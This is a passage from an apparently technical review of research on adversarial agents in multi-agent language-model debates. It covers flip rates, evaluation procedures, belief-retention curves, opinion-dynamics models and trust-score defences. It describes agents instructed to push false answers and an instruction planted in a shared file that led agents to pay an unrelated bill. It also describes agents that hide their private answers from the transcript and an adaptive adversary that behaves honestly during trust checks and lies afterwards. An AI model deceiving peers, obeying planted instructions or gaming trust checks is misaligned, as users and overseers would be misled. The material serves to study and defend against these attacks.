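The team defines the replacement cost as the harmful-revision rate with the adversarial newcomer minus the rate with the honest one, here 54.8 points. Compared with the all-Llama group, the honest newcomer lowered the rate by 53.9 points, while the adversarial one raised it by only 0.9 points. The replacement cost was 16.9 points for GPT-4.1 on the same problems and 11.9 points for a group of much smaller models on school arithmetic.

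The adversary nearly halved the honest agents' final accuracy, even though the penalty was only 0.9 points. The harmful-revision rate could not reflect this drop because it was already close to 100%. The adversary made the agents flip more than three times as often, and about nine in ten flips still ended in a wrong answer.

The choice of rate matters for decisions as well. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely a newcomer would have to be adversarial before adding it does more harm than good on average:

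break-even probability = honest bonus / (honest bonus + adversarial penalty)

With the harmful-revision rate, the break-even probability is 53.9 / 54.8, or 98%, which would justify admitting an agent that is almost certainly hostile. With final accuracy, the bonus is 29.3 points and the penalty is 20.0, so the break-even probability falls to 59%. For the small models, it falls from 77% to about 34%. Accuracy is the safer basis for this decision because it counts the agents' final answers.

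The team recognized the ceiling and added a measure that avoids it. The new measure is the share of questions on which at least one honest agent ends up wrong, counting only questions that every honest agent first answered correctly. When one of three Llama agents was adversarial, this share rose from 13.6% to 30.8%, while the harmful-revision rate fell from 89.1% to 87.2%. The increase probably understates the attack's effect, because the clean group had three honest agents that could fail and the attacked group had only two. If agents failed independently, the rates per agent would be about 5% and 17%.

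Replacing one of the two remaining honest Llama agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b lowered the share to 6.1%. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that a different kind of honest model can protect a group that already contains an adversary. That may be right, but the 6.1% covers both the remaining Llama agent and gpt-oss-120b, so some of the improvement could come from swapping in a stronger model, even if the Llama agent is as easy to mislead as before. Publishing the flip rate for the Llama agent alone would show whether it became harder to mislead.

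### Why studies disagree about the direction of flips

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports more flips from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct, the opposite of what Hao and colleagues found. Groups of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, debated for two rounds. Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on a test of common sense, in seven of ten on MMLU and in four of ten on school arithmetic. Promising agents a payoff for correct answers did not reduce harmful flips, and in many cases they became more common.

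Differences in starting accuracy explain at least part of the disagreement. Hao and colleagues studied only questions that had divided the agents, where 37% of first answers were correct, so more answers could improve than get worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* includes questions on which the agents agreed, and some of its groups began above 90%. Such a group can have more harmful flips than helpful ones even if each correct answer is very unlikely to flip. The losses in accuracy are still real, but the study had no control in which agents answered again without peers, so it cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of answering again.

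More recent models have produced far fewer flips, though on a different kind of question. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 opinion questions. These questions have no right answers, so only the raw flip rate can be measured. In the two-member debates, agents switched options in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. Across all the debates, 92.2% to 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones.

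The agents' statements about whether they agreed were a poor guide to these flips. When Qian secretly instructed one agent to oppose its partner, the share of partners that reported leaning toward disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share that changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. Analysts should therefore identify flips by comparing answers, not by judging the tone of a transcript.

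A peer can weaken an agent's position without causing a flip. Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier position 6.74 out of 7 after reading neutral filler text. In exchanges where both sides kept disagreeing, it still held its position after reading a peer's objection, but rated it 5.81.

Comparing these low rates with GPT-4o's 37% doesn't show that newer models are steadier. The questions here had no correct answers, the debates were not limited to questions that divided the agents, and nobody told the agents to reconsider.

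### A procedure for attributing harmful flips

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems with the following steps:

1. **Record first answers.** Each honest agent answers before it reads any message. This fixes two denominators for the rest of the test, the agents that began right and those that began wrong.
2. **Run a no-peer control.** The same agents answer again from the same first answers, with the same wording and for the same number of rounds, but see no peer messages.
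3. **Run an honest-peer control.** An honest agent takes the adversary's seat, ideally a copy of the same model, so that only its aim differs.
4. **Run the attack.** The evaluator scores the same honest agents as in the two controls.
5. **Repeat every condition.** Several runs from each first answer give the probability of a flip, which is more informative than labelling an agent stable after one call.
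6. **Publish the counts.** These should cover all three directions of change. Refusals, retreats to "inconclusive" and unreadable answers need a category of their own, because dropping them would change the denominators.

If H is the harmful-flip rate in each condition, the total increase splits into two parts:

H_attack − H_alone = (H_honest − H_alone) + (H_attack − H_honest)

The first bracket is the effect of ordinary discussion, and the second is the effect of the adversary. Hao and colleagues' data give a rough idea of the first. H_alone was 23.6% for GPT-4o. When agents could see their peers' answers, 501 of the 1,918 that were initially correct adopted a wrong one, so H_honest was at least 26.1%.

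The no-peer control needs as many rounds as the debate. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) matched the two round by round, removing only the peers' responses from each control message. After three rounds, debate produced 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more unanimous wrong answers than the control, depending on the model. If the control had re-asked the agents only once, this difference would have combined the effect of the peers with that of two extra attempts.

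Extra text can also cause flips. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) measured harmful-flip rates in six small models. The rate was 10.3% after a plain request to double-check and 19.7% after six lines of neutral reminders. When the six lines asserted a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone, the rate was 66.5%, and attributing them to numbered people lowered it to 57.4%. The no-peer control should therefore include neutral filler. Evaluators also need an unattributed version of the attack to test whether it matters that the claims come from peers, or only that they are repeated.

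Finally, the uncertainty intervals should treat the question as the unit of evidence. Agents that answer the same question tend to fail together, so five agents on one question provide less evidence than five agents on five different questions. The usual remedy is a clustered bootstrap. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, includes every agent and run for each question drawn, and recalculates the flip rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

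Hao and colleagues obtained an interval of 27.5% to 31.2% this way for the 29.30% rate of strict conformity. Treating all 3,277 pairs as independent would give about 27.7% to 30.9%, so clustering widened the interval only modestly. Clustering can matter more when a study repeats its questions. Nilayam and colleagues ran each debate three times at the lowest available temperature and pooled the results as if they were independent. If the three runs had been identical, the correct intervals would be about 1.7 times as wide. When the interval is for a difference between two conditions, each draw should include a question's results from both, so that variation in question difficulty cancels out.

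## Measuring how long correct beliefs last across turns

A flip rate compares an agent's answers at two points and misses any changes in between. An agent that drops the right answer in the second round and returns to it in the fourth looks the same as one that never changed its answer. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to check each agent's answer after every round and plot the results as a curve.

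### Retention, first flips and recovery

Belief retention, R(t), is the share of initially correct honest agents that still hold the correct answer after t turns. Here one turn is one round of messages. A stricter curve, S(t), counts only the agents that have given the correct answer at every check so far:

R(t) = agents correct after turn t / agents correct at the start

S(t) = agents correct at every check up to turn t / agents correct at the start

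S(t) never rises, but R(t) can rise when agents recover. The gap between them is the share of agents that lost the correct answer and have since regained it. An agent drops out of both curves whether it switches to "inconclusive" or to the adversary's answer, so a full record also needs a curve for the share of honest agents that hold the adversary's answer.

Other measures follow individual agents. The turn of first flip is when an agent first loses the correct answer, and the number of flips is how many times it changes its answer. The recovery rate is the share of agents that regain the correct answer within a set number of turns after losing it. If the adversary leaves partway through, some honest agents may hold its answer at that point. Persistence is the share of those agents that still hold it some turns later.

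### Two groups that end in the same place

In the nine-agent example, six honest agents start with the right answer. The table follows those six through five turns in two invented groups.

| Turn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, correct now | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Group A, never lost it | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Group B, correct now | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
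| Group B, never lost it | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both groups end with 50% retention. In group A, three agents lose the right answer in the first turn and no agent changes its answer after that, for three flips. In group B, all six agents lose the right answer at some point, four regain it, and one of those four loses it again, for 11 flips.

The seventh honest agent and the two adversaries back the wrong answer throughout, so the right answer needs five votes to win. Group B would still choose the right answer in a vote after turn 2, so a designer could prevent the error by ending the discussion early. Group A would already choose the wrong answer by turn 1, so a defence has to work before or during the first exchange.

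Even with averages over the whole discussion, which group did better can depend on the measure. Agents in group A kept the right answer for an average of 2.5 turns before first losing it, compared with 2.0 in group B. But group B's agents held the right answer for more turns in total, 3.3 on average compared with 2.5, because many of them came back to it.

### Borrowing from research on sycophancy

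Researchers have developed similar measures for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. These tests usually involve one model and one persistent user. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. Its Turn of Flip metric measures how long a model holds the position it should defend, with a maximum of 5, and its Number of Flip metric counts the model's reversals.

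When the user just kept disagreeing, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.83 on Turn of Flip and reversed itself 2.63 times per conversation, while GPT-4o scored 4.67 and hardly ever reversed itself. But GPT-4o scored only 1.23 when the user's questions assumed a stereotype that it should have challenged. A low score can also mean the model was wrong from its first reply. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by counting the turns until a correct answer becomes incorrect.

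If an agent stays correct until the test ends, the evaluator knows only that any flip would have come later. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving these agents out, or recording them as failures at the last turn, makes the group's correct beliefs seem shorter-lived than they are.

Survival analysis, the statistics of how long something lasts before an event, is designed for censored data. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to nine models that faced up to eight hostile follow-up prompts, using only conversations that began with a correct answer. The basic quantity is the hazard, h(t), the probability that an agent first loses the correct answer at turn t, given that it has held on until then. The survival curve follows from it:

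S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

In group A, the hazard is 0.5 at turn 1 and zero afterwards. In group B, it rises from 0.17 to 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and finally 1. A designer can therefore use the hazard to see when protection matters most.

The standard name for the average number of turns before a first loss (2.5 and 2.0 in the example) is restricted mean survival time. It is the area under the survival curve up to the end of the test. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for agents that can end an episode at any of 20 steps.

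The hazard can fall even if agents don't become more resistant. Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change of subject between prompts raised the risk of a wrong answer, while a large total amount of change was associated with a lower risk. They suggest that the surviving conversations had adapted. But fragile conversations fail early, so those that survive several changes may be about questions the model could already answer reliably.

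The test also has to run for enough turns. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in conversations with users, only 6% of the failures came in the model's first reply, and 57% to 63% came in the last two. *SPINE* (2026) applies pressure for up to 25 turns and adapts each challenge to the model's previous reply. In groups with an adversary, however, much of the damage can come in the first round.

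### Ten agents over sixteen rounds

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, tracked agents' private answers through a group discussion. Ten copies of one model discussed a factual question, such as who wrote a certain novel, for 16 rounds. Zero, one or three of them were adversaries that argued for the same plausible false answer. Each honest agent had a name, an occupation and instructions to chat naturally, but no warning about an attacker. Each agent spoke once per round, in random order, and could read the current round and the previous five.

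After every round, the researchers gave each honest agent a private probe containing the factual question and the agent's recent memory of the discussion. A judge model classified the reply and the agent's public statements about the false answer.

The experiment used six models and 143 questions from three datasets. The team selected questions for which a screening model rarely or never gave the chosen false answer on its own.

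| Adversarial agents | Honest agents ending on the false answer | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | up to 3% |
| 1 | 44.8% | 19% to 74% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 27% to 81% |

A single adversary did about three-quarters as much damage as three. These results do not depend much on the judge. When a model from another family reclassified a sample of replies, the estimate for three adversaries fell only from 60.5% to 57.8%.

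The 0.6% is a baseline for one particular false answer, so it is little help in estimating how often honest groups go wrong in other ways. The other two figures only approximate the complement of belief retention, because they include honest agents that never knew the right answer and leave out those that lost it and became uncertain.

In a separate comparison, being with other honest agents gave little protection on average. 45.6% of honest agents ended on the false answer when alone with one adversary, compared with 39.3% in a group of ten, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied widely by model. GPT-OSS-120B's rate fell from 83.3% alone with the adversary to 45.9% in the group, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's rose from 46.7% to 70.7%.

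### False answers that never reach the chat

In this experiment, a turn is one agent's message, and an exposed turn is one after an adversary has spoken. With three adversaries, honest agents privately held the false answer in 51.6% of exposed turns but publicly endorsed it in 19.7%.

Agents that held the false answer usually ignored the claim (36.6% of their turns) or hedged (21.2%). They endorsed it in 34.3% of turns and rejected it in 7.4%. In a discussion about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, an honest agent privately gave the adversaries' answer, Orchies, both before and after it spoke. In the chat, it only said that many agents had come across Amsterdam, the right answer, and asked about the discrepancy.

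Agents that still held the right answer were not reliable defenders of it either. They rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns and otherwise mostly hedged or ignored it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model what such silence costs. In their model, discussion can overturn a wrong initial majority only if agents withhold dissent at a rate below

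c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here γ is the net rate at which agents shift toward the right answer after seeing dissent, and a is the rate at which they adopt an answer someone else stated. If γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, agents must withhold less than 40% of their dissent.

A monitor that reads only the transcript would therefore miss most of the contamination, but a final vote would reveal it. With three adversaries, about four of the seven honest agents ended on the false answer on average. Adding the adversaries' own votes gives the false answer about seven votes out of ten.

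### Checking the timing and wording of the probes

Timing seems to explain little of the gap between private and public answers. It could create a gap if an agent spoke while it still held the right answer, heard a persuasive message later in the round and then gave the false answer in its probe. But Huang and colleagues found that 87.7% of the false answers recorded after a round were already there before it. They also compared what first speakers said with the probe before the round, and what last speakers said with the probe after it, so that no other message came between speech and probe. Agents with a false answer still hedged or ignored the claim in 54% to 56% of these turns, compared with 57.8% overall.

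The probe's wording is a more serious concern, because the instruction to answer from their knowledge "and what was discussed" could lead agents to summarize the discussion. The researchers therefore rebuilt the probes from saved transcripts and asked the same agents different questions. The table gives results for a sample of the questions, measured after the last round with three adversaries.

| What the probe asked for | Honest agents giving the false answer |
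|---|---|
| An answer based on knowledge and the discussion | 58.8% |
| The answer the agent itself believed correct | 53.1% |
| The same, with the agent's own messages anonymized | 53.9% |
| The answer the group had settled on | 61.5% |

When asked for their own view, agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and went back to the true answer in 9.1% of cases. Anonymizing their earlier messages made almost no difference, so a tendency to stay consistent with their own messages probably doesn't explain the result. Some agents did distinguish the group's view from their own, since 13.7% of those that said the group had settled on the false answer gave the true one as their own view.

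The wording mattered a good deal for some models, though. Asking for the agent's own view lowered the rate from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma-4 but barely changed it for Mistral-Small-3.2. Evaluators should therefore ask at least two versions of the question, one about the agent's own answer and one about the group's.

All four versions gave the agent the same recent messages, so they test the effect of wording, not dependence on context. A private probe measures what an agent answers given what it has just read. Discussion doesn't alter the model, and an agent with an empty memory would answer much as it did at the start. Agents could read back only five rounds, so the false answer probably lasted through all 16 because other agents kept repeating it. The adversaries never left, so the experiment can't show how long the false answer would have lasted without them.

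### Early collapse and spread through honest agents

With three adversaries, five of the six models reached half of their final rate of false answers within one round. About 80% of the eventual damage occurred by round 4, and the curves then flattened. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, had the lowest rate after the first round (23%), so a one-round test would have ranked it as the most robust model, but it finished with the highest rate (76%).

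The false answer also seems to have spread through honest agents that had already adopted it. An agent without it had a 9% chance of adopting it in a given round if no honest peer held it, and a 66% chance if five or more did. Part of this increase may come from differences in how obscure the questions were. On an obscure question, more peers will already have switched and each remaining agent will be easier to persuade, even if the peers have no influence on one another. An experiment could separate peer influence from the effect of obscurity by scripting how many honest peers repeat the false answer on each question.

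What an agent said publicly also predicted what it would answer next. Among agents that held the right answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false claim held the false answer after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. A public endorsement is a useful warning sign whether it weakens the agent's own belief or reflects doubt the agent already had.

A model's accuracy before the discussion poorly predicted whether its agents would keep their correct answers. On one dataset, Hy3-preview and GPT-OSS-120B both answered 85% of the questions correctly before the discussion. With three adversaries, Hy3-preview's agents ended on the false answer for 25% of the facts they had known, compared with 80% for GPT-OSS-120B's agents. Six models are too few to establish how knowledge and robustness relate in general, but the difference between these two shows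 that robustness to adversaries has to be tested separately from accuracy.

### Public agreement without private change

Other experiments have found the opposite pattern, in which agents agree publicly and dissent privately. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah et al., 2026), pairs of agents discussed decisions such as whether to submit a manuscript. At every turn, each agent also gave an answer that its partner never saw. When one agent had something to lose by disagreeing openly, for example because its partner could affect its career, that agent's public and private decisions differed about 40% of the time, compared with 3% in the baseline. The rate was around 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and above 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

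In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) placed 20 agents in discussions of a policy or social norm and instructed 16 of them to oppose it privately. Between 64% and 94% of these opponents, depending on the model, went along with the norm in public. Their instructions also said they wanted to fit in. Without that goal or the suggestion that everyone else agreed, 52% to 92% still conformed. These rates count neutral statements as conformity. The private probe came before the discussion, so the experiment can't show whether the opponents kept their views.

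The two patterns are compatible because the situations differ. In these two experiments, agents had an assigned view or role and a social reason to hide disagreement. In *Believed but Not Said*, agents answered a factual question with imperfect knowledge and no stated reason to please anyone, so they could use a peer's claim as information. Huang and colleagues point to a similar contrast in humans, who tend to agree outwardly with a majority but change their private judgment in response to a minority.

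The wording of the private question may also contribute. YS asked agents what they "TRULY" thought and promised that nobody else would see the reply, which hints that a different answer might be appropriate. A confidential reply is still written for an audience, even if only the experimenter, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues explicitly do not treat such replies as privileged access to a model's beliefs.

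### After the adversary leaves

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, tested whether a false claim outlasts the agent that made it. Five agents had to work out where an object ended up after several moves. Each had seen only some of the moves, and two had seen the last one. The agents voted privately before any communication, after exchanging testimony and after each of three rounds of discussion.

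In the main experiment, one of the two witnesses to the last move either told the truth or lied. At least three of the other four agents ended on the right location in 72.5% of honest runs and 14.2% of deceptive ones. About 85% of this difference was present after the exchange of testimony, before the discussion began. *Believed but Not Said* also found that most of the damage came early.

In a further test with GPT-5.5, the adversary, as key witness, gave its testimony and then left, taking no part in the discussion or the vote. The remaining agents reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 runs when the witness said nothing relevant before leaving, but in only 37 of 120 when it gave false testimony. Its seat was empty during the vote in both conditions, so the drop of 46.7 percentage points is a belief effect in the sense used in the four-tally table.

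The results were similar whether the deceiver left or stayed. Staying led more agents to cite the false testimony but did little more damage. In the last round of the runs where the deceiver left, 273 honest agents still cited the false testimony and 197 adopted its conclusion.

The false testimony stayed on a shared board that every agent could read throughout, even after the adversary left, which affects what we can conclude about persistence. Deleting the message once the adversary left would show how much of the effect depended on honest agents repeating it.

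The task also gave agents a good reason for doubt. The researchers designed the deceptive runs so that the public evidence fitted either the deceiver or the honest witness being unreliable. An agent that had not seen the last move could reasonably answer "unknown". In the main experiment, about half of the deceptive runs without a correct majority ended with no agreement, and the other half ended with a majority for the false location. More than three-quarters of the first votes were "unknown", so the lie mostly stopped agents from finding the truth, rather than destroying correct beliefs they already held.

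### Facts that drop out of the discussion

An agent that has lost the right answer needs evidence to recover it, and discussion can remove that evidence. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background of contested ethical and news questions into short factual statements and distributed these among agents. After each of three rounds, the researchers checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

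When GPT-4.1 agents discussed news questions and all read one another's messages, the group's retention of important facts fell from 100% to 65.9%, then 43.5%, then 32.2%. Without interaction, agents lost 19.2% over three rounds. Most of the 67.8-point loss therefore came with the discussion, even though no agent was adversarial.

These figures describe what agents wrote. An agent may leave out a fact that it would still give in a private probe, just as Huang and colleagues' agents left out their false answers. But if no agent repeats the fact, the agents that never received it can't use it.

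Wan and colleagues then gave one agent a piece of misinformation and an opposing position. With all agents connected, 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained the misinformation. Among cases where the misinformation entered early, only 12.6% ended with a conclusion free of it. GPT-4.1 had recognized all of these false claims when it could read the whole news article.

The paper also reports that adding the malicious agent cut the retention of important facts from 46.5% to 19.3%. In the main results, however, 46.5% is the figure for ethical questions. The malicious-agent test used news questions, for which the figure is 32.2%. If 32.2% is the right baseline, the malicious agent reduced retention by about 13 percentage points instead of 27.

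### Why honest agents in MADBench rarely switched

The 3.26% correct-to-wrong rate in *MADBench* looks very low by comparison, especially since three of its five agents were colluding. The two experiments differ in several ways that could affect this rate.

| | *Believed but Not Said* | *MADBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial agents | 1 or 3 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Rounds of discussion | 16 | 1 |
| Honest agents' instructions | Chat naturally | Solve the question and review the other answers |
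| Sources of evidence | The model's own knowledge | Documents that agents could search again |
| Answer that counts | Reply to a private probe | Answer reported to the orchestrator |
| Models | Six, none of them GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

The number of rounds can't account for most of the gap, because in every model that Huang and colleagues tested, at least 23% of the honest agents already held the false answer after a single round with three adversaries. The number of adversaries can't explain it either, since *MADBench* had proportionally more. The adversaries in *Believed but Not Said* were also not better equipped, because their instructions forbade them to invent citations.

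Some of the difference comes from the denominators, because the 60.5% also covers honest agents that did not begin with the right answer. But the two most knowledgeable models in *Believed but Not Said* still lost 25% and 80% of the facts they had known.

Access to documents and the instruction to review other answers are more likely explanations. In *MADBench*, an honest agent could search again after reading its peers' claims, and every answer had to include evidence. But searching again doesn't always help. In the film debate where both honest agents backed away from *Avatar*, both had searched again, and one reported that the documents did not clearly confirm the 2024 ranking.

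*MADBench* may also miss some changes in belief, because it scores the answer that an agent reports to the orchestrator and has no private probe. An agent must state an answer, so it is less able to stay silent than in an open chat, but it could still report one answer and give another in private.

*MADBench* includes a case where agents converged quickly. Liu and colleagues planted an instruction in a shared file, then asked five agents to update an address. The instruction made the agents read an unrelated bill. At first, two of the five recommended paying it. After one round of debate, all five did, and the orchestrator made the payment. The agents were deciding what to do, and they could not look up the answer in a document as they could for a question about box-office revenue.

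Because the two experiments differ in many ways, only new runs can identify the cause. One useful test would repeat *Believed but Not Said* with a searchable set of documents and no other change, then with the instruction to review other answers but no documents. Adding private probes to *MADBench* would show whether its honest agents' private beliefs were as steady as their reported answers.

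## Models of how one agent shifts the others

A retention curve shows when honest agents lose the right answer, but not how far one persistent agent could eventually shift them. Simple equations for how opinions spread among people make predictions about this, and researchers have recently begun to test these equations on language models.

### Averaging, with and without attachment to a first view

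In the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's new belief is a weighted average of the beliefs it hears:

b_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

Here b_i(t) is agent i's belief after round t, the probability it gives to the correct answer. The weight w_ij is how much agent i relies on agent j, and agents can also rely on themselves. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

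Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added attachment to an agent's first view:

b_i(t+1) = γ_i b_i(0) + (1 − γ_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

The attachment γ_i (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the formula reduces to the DeGroot model, and at 1 the agent never changes its opinion. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) writes θ instead of γ, and *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses λ = 1 − γ, so a high λ means low attachment.

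Suppose three honest agents start with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and an adversary stays at 0. Each honest agent gives every agent, including itself, a weight of ¼. The Friedkin-Johnsen columns use an attachment of 0.5 for the honest agents.

| Round | DeGroot, honest agents | Friedkin-Johnsen, agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 each | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
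| 2 | 0.45 each | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.34 each | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Limit | 0 each | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

In round 1, the four beliefs average 0.60. Under DeGroot, every honest agent adopts that average. Under Friedkin-Johnsen, agent 1 moves to 0.75, which is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.60.

Without the adversary, the honest agents would average 0.8 under either model. With it, the DeGroot agents lose a quarter of their remaining belief in every round after the first, because a quarter of their weight goes to an agent at 0. If the question has two options, all three flip in round 2, and they eventually reach the adversary's belief. Attachment stops them short. Their average settles at

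m = 0.8γ / (0.25 + 0.75γ)

which is 0.64 when γ is 0.5 but only 0.40 when γ is 0.2. The tipping point, where m is one half, is at γ ≈ 0.29.

In the DeGroot model, a larger group only delays the adversary's takeover. If nine honest agents start with an average belief of 0.8 and face one adversary, with equal weights for all, their average is still 0.58 after three rounds and drops below 0.5 in the fifth. A short debate could therefore end with the right answer even though the adversary would win a longer one.

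For any set of weights, *Intransigence or compromise* gives the final beliefs under Friedkin-Johnsen as

b(∞) = (I − (I − Γ)W)⁻¹ Γ b(0)

where b(0) and b(∞) list the agents' first and final beliefs, W is the table of weights, Γ has the attachments on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. Under mild conditions, the formula makes each final belief a weighted average of the starting beliefs.

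### How well the model fits language-model agents

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model to debates among copies of six language models. Each group had four to eight agents, including one adversary instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The agents discussed 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing a software tool. In each of ten rounds, every agent reported a probability for each option. The agents never saw the equations, which the team fitted to these probabilities afterwards.

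The fitted model explained most of the variation in beliefs, with an R² of 0.851 to 0.982 depending on the language model and the task. When the team fitted it to rounds 0 to 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, R² was 0.766 to 0.968. The fit was among the best for Gemini 3 Flash and the worst for Ministral-3-14B.

These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. Abedini and colleagues note that beliefs usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round 7 might also score well, but they don't compare the model with such a forecast. The prompts also told agents how readily to change their minds, which may have made them behave more like the model.

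Other attempts to fit these models have had mixed results. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that the DeGroot model fitted DeepSeek V3's behavior almost perfectly, but neither model fitted Mistral Large's well. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites another study in which agents did not reach the consensus that the DeGroot model predicts. Influence can also vary from question to question. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) treats the final belief as a weighted average whose weights depend on the input, so weights fitted to one set of questions may not fit another.

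### The reach of one stubborn agent

Abedini and colleagues show that if honest agents have no attachment to their first views, a single agent that never moves eventually brings every agent connected to it to its own belief. It needs no special competence or reputation. With some attachment, its influence has a limit. In a group where all agents hear one another, the adversary's share of the group's final average belief is

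r = 1/N + w_a(N − 1)ψ / (N(1 − ψ(1 − w_a)))

N is the number of agents, w_a is the weight each honest agent gives the adversary, and ψ is how strongly other agents' beliefs influence an honest agent. In the four-agent example, ψ = 1 − γ = 0.5, so r = 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40.

The 0.25 term is the adversary's own entry in the average, which is vote corruption, and the 0.15 term is its effect through the honest agents, which is belief contamination. The group's final average is 0.48, so a rule that averages beliefs would reject the right answer. The average would be 0.64 if the rule left out the adversary's entry, and 0.60 if the adversary had entered its belief without persuading anyone. The attack needed both routes, so in the four-tally table's terms the damage is pure interaction.

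Position matters too. In a star network, a hub talks to every other agent, and the others (the leaves) talk only to the hub. The model predicts that an adversary does most damage as the hub, less in a fully connected group and least as a leaf. The experiments with six agents produced the same order:

| Adversary's position | Predicted share of influence, if ψ = 0.5 and weights are equal | Measured attack success |
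|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 58% | 65% |
| Fully connected group | 31% | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 23% | 24% |

The close match is partly luck, because 0.5 is an assumed value and the two columns measure different things. Attack success here is the rate at which honest agents go from right to wrong on questions that all of them had right by the end of a clean run. It excludes the adversary's own answer, so it measures belief contamination.

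### Trust scores as a defence

The formula suggests three ways to limit an adversary's influence: add honest agents, make them more stubborn, or reduce the weight they give the adversary. The first two generally helped in the experiments, but extra agents cost more to run, and stubborn agents also resist good corrections. Abedini and colleagues therefore focused on the third, testing trust scores.

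In their system, a central manager sometimes asks questions with known answers and scores each agent's first reply, before its peers can influence it. The manager attaches the scores to the agents' messages and tells the recipients to favour trusted peers over a simple majority. The team tested three versions:

- **Warm-up:** ten questions before the main task set the scores, which then stay fixed. A score is the agent's accuracy squared, so 80% accuracy gives a trust score of 0.64.
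- **Occasional checks:** all agents start with a score of 0.5, and the manager updates the scores on a random 20% of the questions in the main task.
- **Both:** the warm-up sets the scores and the occasional checks adjust them.

The team also tested an adaptive adversary that answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying afterwards. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Adversary and defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
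|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, occasional checks | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary, warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive, warm-up | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Adaptive, both | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Against an ordinary adversary, the warm-up lowered the average across the five models from 0.22 to 0.07. Against the adaptive adversary, it was far worse than no defence, because agents had instructions to follow a liar with an excellent record. Adding occasional checks brought the average back down to 0.22, the same as with no defence, though two models did better than without trust scores and three did worse.

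The adaptive adversary was a worst case because it knew which questions belonged to the warm-up. The scheme also needs a trusted manager and a supply of questions with known answers. An adversary could keep a high score by being honest except on one chosen topic. It could also do so by answering correctly at first and arguing for a wrong answer later, because only first replies count toward the score. The results also average over the adversary's position. A leaf hears only from the hub, so it has no other peer to trust if the hub is the adversary.

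### Beliefs that leave their starting range

In both averaging models, every belief stays between the lowest and highest starting beliefs in the group. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that real agents' beliefs sometimes move outside that range. They gave three copies of a model the same list of symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. In each of five further rounds, each agent saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, although no agent had started that high.

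To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu add a hidden anchor, a_i, which attracts the agent whatever its neighbours say:

b_i(t+1) = b_i(t) + α Σ_j (b_j(t) − b_i(t)) + β_i (a_i − b_i(t))

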